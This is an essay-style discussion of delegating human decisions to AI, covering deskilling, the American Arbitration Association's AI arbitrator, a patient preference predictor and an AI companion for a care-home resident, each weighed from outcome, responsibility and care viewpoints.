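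Yang replies that even highly capable AI advisers need not make people defer to them. Yang borrows Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku's distinction between *deferring*, which is giving up your own judgement in favour of another's, and *heeding*, which is considering another's opinion carefully but still deciding for yourself. Yang thinks AI can't bear responsibility, so people remain answerable and have a strong reason to heed rather than defer. A hospital committee allocating organs could let AI compile the medical data and then spend its time discussing whether length of life matters more than quality. If the AI recommended a different patient from the one the members favoured, they would have to examine its reasons and their own, which is good practice whoever turned out to be right.

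Yang considers the objection that people will take the easy option, like someone who knows a walk would do him good but stays in front of the television. Yang replies that more is at stake in moral decisions. Cummings cites a flight-simulator study that gives this some support, in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer mistakes through trusting the automation. But Dr Reid was answerable for Mr Okafor's refusal, at least on paper, and still deferred to the software. Responsibility encourages people to think only if they have the time and information to do so and expect someone to question them.

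Another objection is that routine tasks may build judgement, so the committee could lose something by no longer reading the files. Yang would restrict children's reliance on AI but trust adults to stay engaged, because their judgement has already developed. This overlooks new professionals, such as a 23-year-old caseworker who hasn't yet learned to judge claims.

None of the experiments or colonoscopy studies measured moral judgement. Someone who turns a dial towards profit may be just as perceptive as before with a frightened patient, and finding adenomas is a visual skill. The claim that delegation erodes moral judgement therefore rests on argument and analogy. An office could test it by giving officials invented claims that each contain an important but easily missed detail, such as a landlord's notice to leave. It could count how many officials notice the detail and respond, before the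 software is introduced and every year afterwards, and compare the results with those from an office that doesn't use the software. Without such a test, a decline might go unrecorded, because no laboratory result would show that a caseworker had stopped noticing when people are afraid.

### Signs to look for and what to do

Some signs are visible without a formal study. Officials may start to explain refusals by quoting the score, ask claimants fewer questions, or be unable to say what would have changed their minds. Managers may know their target but not what the software does to meet it. Staff may also dread working without the system. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses in an American survey worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. This suggests that many would welcome a chance to practise, though it doesn't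 prove that they are losing skills.

An organisation can keep some cases entirely for people, from the first meeting to explaining the result. It should choose some of these at random, because if people get only the cases the software can't handle, newcomers have no easy ones to learn on. Officials who already decide a few claims each week without the software would also need to meet some of those claimants, since reading files gives them little practice in noticing how a person is affected.

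Managers who give software a goal such as "reduce overpayments" should also state which claims it may refuse and what it must never do to reach that goal. If the system learns from examples and nobody can write out its rules, the manager can read 20 of the refusals that her goal produces and approve them in writing before the system goes live. That would make it hard for her to say later that she didn't know about them. She could also sit in on a few appeals each month, which would bring her closer to the people her target affects. Staff should be free to do a task themselves rather than delegate it, as Köbis and colleagues recommend.

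Doctors who use AI need regular sessions without it, and the hospital needs to record the results. Hospitals could easily copy the Polish centres, which switched their system on or off according to the date. A hospital needs about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80 percent chance of identifying a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28 to 22 percent. One doctor's results are much less informative, because someone whose true rate is 28 percent could easily score anywhere from 16 to 40 percent over 50 patients. The hospital can test individuals on recorded examinations in which it already knows where the adenomas are, and can give trainees the same test before they start using AI routinely.

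## Three decisions worked through: an arbitration, an unconscious patient, a lonely resident

A roofing contractor, a daughter at a hospital bedside and the manager of a care home can all ask the same questions about delegation, but a different question may decide each case. They may also disagree about which answers matter most. An *outcome-centred* assessor cares mainly about how the people affected will fare. A *responsibility-centred* assessor asks who really makes the decision and who is accountable for it. A *care-centred* assessor looks at how the relationships between the people involved will change. Most people combine these views, but separating them makes it easier to see where the criteria conflict.

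### An AI arbitrator for building disputes

In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and courts will usually enforce the result. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a leading arbitration provider, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, the system was trained on more than 1,500 past rulings in construction arbitrations, and limiting it to documents excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable.

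Suppose a roofer claims 40,000 dollars from a builder, who replies that the work was late. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the case would go like this:

1. The roofer files her claim and pays 2,500 dollars. The builder has ten business days to agree to the procedure. If he refuses, she gets her money back.
2. She submits her evidence and arguments, he responds, and she replies. Each step has a limit of ten business days.
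3. The AI summarises the claims, the evidence and the law, and both sides can comment on the summaries.
4. The AI analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association's list, though either side can object. The association's *AI Arbitrator* explains that the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft.

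The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026) found that many lawyers liked the idea but were reluctant to be the first to use it.

The evidence of savings is also thin. The association advertises decisions that are 20 to 25 percent faster and at least 35 percent cheaper. It published nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributes them to "early testing". Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the association's claim that cases could fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 40 to 50 percent. But if both sides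 use all their time, the deadlines in the rules add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the stage for comments.

The roofer's decision depends on what she can do about a mistake. After the award, she can ask only for clerical, typographical or calculation errors to be corrected. American courts can overturn awards only on narrow grounds, such as bias or misconduct, and the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government he doubted that an invented citation would be enough by itself. Whether the arbitrator can care hardly matters here, and the objection to machine judges is weak when two firms choose one for themselves.

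She therefore has to catch any mistake before the arbitrator signs, but she can catch only some kinds. She can point out that the AI's summary leaves out a week of storms, but if its draft misreads the contract's clause on bad weather, she won't know until she has lost. The association could largely solve this by showing both sides the draft and giving them a few days to comment. Until it does, two cautious firms could use an option in the rules to make the award advisory.

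Her consent also needs scrutiny. The American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter* reports that smaller companies and people without lawyers make up nearly 40 percent of its commercial and construction cases. A roofer who picks the procedure because legal fees would use up her 40,000 dollars chooses sensibly. But parties can agree to it in advance, so a large builder could put the procedure in its standard contract, and she might accept it with the rest of the terms because she needs the work.

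The main question for the association is whether the human arbitrator really decides the case, since the validity of its awards may depend on it. The association's descriptions of the tool's role differ. Under the rules, the parties consent to "have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision", but the association says on its website that the tool does not make case decisions on its own.

A Quebec court has already annulled an award over this issue. An arbitrator had dismissed a clinic's claim for 1.225 million Canadian dollars as too late. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that every legal authority in his award was fictitious. The arbitrator said he had written the award himself and then asked an AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. In April 2026 the court held that AI may assist an arbitrator but must not drive the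 decision, and it ordered the parties to appoint someone else.

If the arbitrator's account is true, the AI did less in Quebec than it does in the association's procedure, where it writes the whole first draft. The association's users agree to this, though, and a person is supposed to check the draft. Those safeguards may not be enough in California, which enacted a law on 30 September 2026 that bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, in the words of the official digest reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). An arbitrator who starts from an AI's "preliminary decision" seems open to a challenge under that law. Its effect is uncertain, because Horton thinks federal arbitration law might override an outright state ban on AI in arbitration.

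The American Arbitration Association argues in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* that the human arbitrator must stay responsible because AI has no professional responsibility of its own. But the association's rules shield the arbitrator from liability and bar the parties from calling him to testify. Human arbitrators commonly have similar protection, with good reason, since losing parties would otherwise sue them. Still, it means his responsibility consists mostly of reading the file properly before he signs.

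An outcome-centred assessor would probably let the roofer go ahead, provided the drafts are about as good as ordinary awards. She would change her mind if experienced arbitrators compared the two without knowing which was which and found more serious errors in the AI's. A responsibility-centred assessor would test the reviewers by planting an error in each of 60 drafts. If they missed a third, he would reject the procedure because their signatures would give little assurance. If they caught all 60, they might still miss up to 5 in 100 errors in later drafts, but he could reasonably accept that.

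The care-centred assessor has few objections when two companies argue over an invoice. She would worry more about a sole trader who writes badly and never gets to explain himself to anyone. If people without lawyers often failed to correct wrong summaries, she would want the procedure to include a phone call with the arbitrator.

### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

Mr Banerjee, 71, has had a severe stroke and is on a ventilator. He left no instructions, so the doctors ask his daughter Mira whether he would want them to continue treatment. She has to make a *substituted judgement*, which means choosing as he would, even if she would choose differently herself.

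Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and their surrogates guessed the answers. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time, and did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed the matter with them. A 2011 review by Wendler and Rid found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from making treatment decisions, often for months and sometimes for years.

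Rid and Wendler proposed predicting a patient's wishes from those of similar people. Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggest training a language model on material such as the patient's own emails, posts and earlier medical choices to estimate what he would say if he could speak. They think this would respect him more than a prediction from his age and sex, because it would draw on his own values. They don't report testing a working system.

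Beating 68 percent is a lower bar than it sounds. Smucker and colleagues found in 2000 that simply predicting the most common preference for everybody was about as accurate as asking the surrogates whom older patients had chosen. An average can also conceal which mistakes a method makes. Imagine 100 patients in Mr Banerjee's condition, of whom 70 would want to stop treatment and 30 would want to continue:

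| Method | Right about the 70 who would stop | Right about the 30 who would continue | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always stop | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Ask relatives | 46 | 22 | 68% |
| Personalised predictor | 62 | 18 | 80% |

Always stopping treatment would be right more often than the relatives, but it would end the life of everyone who wanted to live. Though the predictor is more accurate than both, it would stop treatment for 12 people who wanted it, while the relatives would do so for 8. It would also spare 16 more people unwanted treatment than the relatives would. The predictor is therefore better only if an unwanted death is less than four times as bad as unwanted treatment. Many people would put the ratio higher, particularly because doctors can usually stop treatment later but can't reverse a death.

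Such a system is also difficult to test because nobody can ask Mr Banerjee whether it was right. Researchers have to question people who can still answer, and a healthy man's opinion of life on a ventilator may change once he is ill. Mr Banerjee may also have had no settled preference. If he was torn between a longer life and a quicker end, he may never have made that hard choice, and there would be no preference for the model to predict.

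Even if the model passed every test, its prediction would not be a decision made on Mr Banerjee's behalf. Mira may be able to predict with near certainty how her brother will vote, but that doesn't entitle her to fill in his ballot. In Moor's terms, the model would have the ability to decide for Mr Banerjee but not the power. Mira has that power because the law gives it to her or because he chose her.

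People who tried AI agents for advance care planning seem to have had a similar concern. Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, report that participants asked whether the agent would make "their decision or the right decision". They were wary of agents that seemed to refine or improve what they had said, and preferred ones with a clearly limited job. Sim and Choo conclude that the legitimacy of such a system depends less on its accuracy than on clarity about who ultimately decides.

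While he was well, Mr Banerjee could have settled that himself by signing a form telling the doctors to follow the predictor. This would answer much of the objection, because the decision to rely on it would have been his. But it would be an odd delegation, since he would lose the power to revoke it just as the system began to act for him. Someone else would have to hold that power, and Mira is the obvious candidate.

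So for Mr Banerjee, the case depends on how often the model is wrong about people who want to live, while for Mira it depends on whether the decision remains hers. A prediction could relieve her considerably, because she could tell herself that she had followed his wishes. Sim and Choo also think a system with clear limits could ease a surrogate's burden. But if Mira disagrees with the prediction and overrules it, she might find that harder to live with than ordinary doubt. Only a study that followed families afterwards could show whether predictions more often ease the burden or add to it.

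The outcome-centred assessor would use the predictor if it predicted better than relatives did, after weighting the two kinds of error, and would drop it if families who received predictions suffered more in the following year. The responsibility-centred assessor would allow it only as evidence for Mira, who would have to explain her decision to the doctors in her own words. A form like the one described above could change this assessor's mind, especially if Mr Banerjee had seen what the model predicted for him and agreed with it.

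The care-centred assessor is less concerned with the prediction than with how it affects the conversation. Mira, her brother and the doctors might spend an afternoon talking about what sort of man he was, or they might read a percentage off a screen and leave without that discussion. The assessor would welcome the predictor if families who used it talked more. She would also want to know what patients hope for, because some may care more about sparing their children than about an accurate guess.

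### A companion for a lonely resident

Mr Petrov is 82 and lives in a care home. His niece visits on Sundays, a volunteer plays chess with him on Wednesdays, and for most of the week he has nobody to talk to. The manager is considering a talking AI companion for his room.

Companion machines can make people less lonely, at least for a while. In a trial by Robinson and colleagues (2013), 40 residents in New Zealand either had sessions with a robotic seal or carried on with their usual activities. After 12 weeks, loneliness had fallen in the seal group compared with the other group. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that chatting with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as chatting with another person did, while watching videos didn't help. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect, which also appeared in a week-long study.

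A longer study is less encouraging. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned whether they typed or spoke to it and what they talked about. People who used it more each day were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to spend on it, and lonely people may have chatted more. Everyone had the chatbot, so the study also can't show how they would have fared without one.

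The manager can learn little about Mr Petrov from any of this. The conversational studies didn't focus on isolated old people, and a week or a month is short compared with the years he may spend in the home. De Freitas and colleagues also compared the AI with a stranger, not with someone like his niece.

The most important question for Mr Petrov is whether the machine fills hours when he would be alone or replaces people who would have come. On a Tuesday afternoon he would otherwise be watching television, but on Sundays his niece visits, and she might skip a visit because she feels less guilty now that he has company. The manager might let the chess scheme lapse for the same reason. Mr Petrov himself might stay in his room to talk to the machine when the volunteer comes. In all these cases, his loneliness score might improve while he saw fewer people.

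A care-centred assessor would regard that as a loss even if Mr Petrov never complained. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, point out that on most current theories AI systems have no needs that anyone could meet. On Sundays Mr Petrov asks about his niece's new job and gives her son pocket money, but he can't do anything like that for the companion. If the companion told him it had missed him, the objection about deception would apply.

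She would accept the companion for the hours he would otherwise spend alone, but not as a replacement for visits. Sim and Choo make a similar distinction based on their research on peer support in mental health, where AI suggested replies to the supporter. Participants welcomed prompts and moments of relief, but overly directive suggestions made the supporter less present. She would change her mind if the companion brought him more human company, for example by reminding him to ring his niece or finding another resident who plays chess. She would also be more lenient if he had no living relatives and no volunteer would come, provided the home had really looked for one.

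The outcome-centred assessor would try it for three months, measuring his loneliness and counting the visits and phone calls. She would stop the trial if he became lonelier once the novelty had worn off. She might disagree with the care-centred assessor if he saw fewer people but was happier, perhaps because he found his niece's visits tiresome.

The responsibility-centred assessor has no strong view about small talk. He wants to know what happens if Mr Petrov tells the companion at two in the morning that he has chest pain or doesn't want to go on living. He would agree to the companion if a named carer got the message at once and had to act on it. A few test alarms at night would show whether anybody comes, and he would withdraw his agreement if nobody did.

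### When the same finding counts both ways

The assessors can disagree even about what a figure means. If the arbitrators approve 95 of 100 drafts unchanged, the outcome-centred assessor may take this as a sign that the drafts are good, and the responsibility-centred assessor as a sign that nobody is reading them. If nine in ten families follow the predictor, it may have given them confidence, or they may have stopped thinking. Three hours a day with the companion could mean that Mr Petrov enjoys it or that nobody else visits him.

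A different test often helps when more of the same figures would not. Planted errors show whether the arbitrators are reading. If Mira writes down what she thinks her father would want before she sees the prediction, the hospital can find out whether she weighed it against her own view or simply deferred to it. The visitors' book shows whether Mr Petrov's three hours replaced any visits.

Some of the conflict would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. An arbitrator who works through the evidence himself uses up some of the time the parties hoped to save. The more accurate the predictor becomes, the harder it is for Mira to justify disagreeing with it, and the less the decision is hers. If a companion is good enough to cheer up Mr Petrov on Tuesdays, it could also make his niece feel that she needn't come on Sunday.

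Who should settle such a conflict depends on who would bear the loss and whether they can object. The roofer and the builder can decide together how much careful review to pay for, as long as both have a real choice. Mr Petrov can say whether he likes the companion, and the manager can ask him again every month, when his niece isn't in the room. Mr Banerjee can't object, and one of the two possible mistakes would kill him. So if Mira disagrees with the prediction, the doctors have good reason to continue treatment for a few days while the family talks, unless he is suffering.
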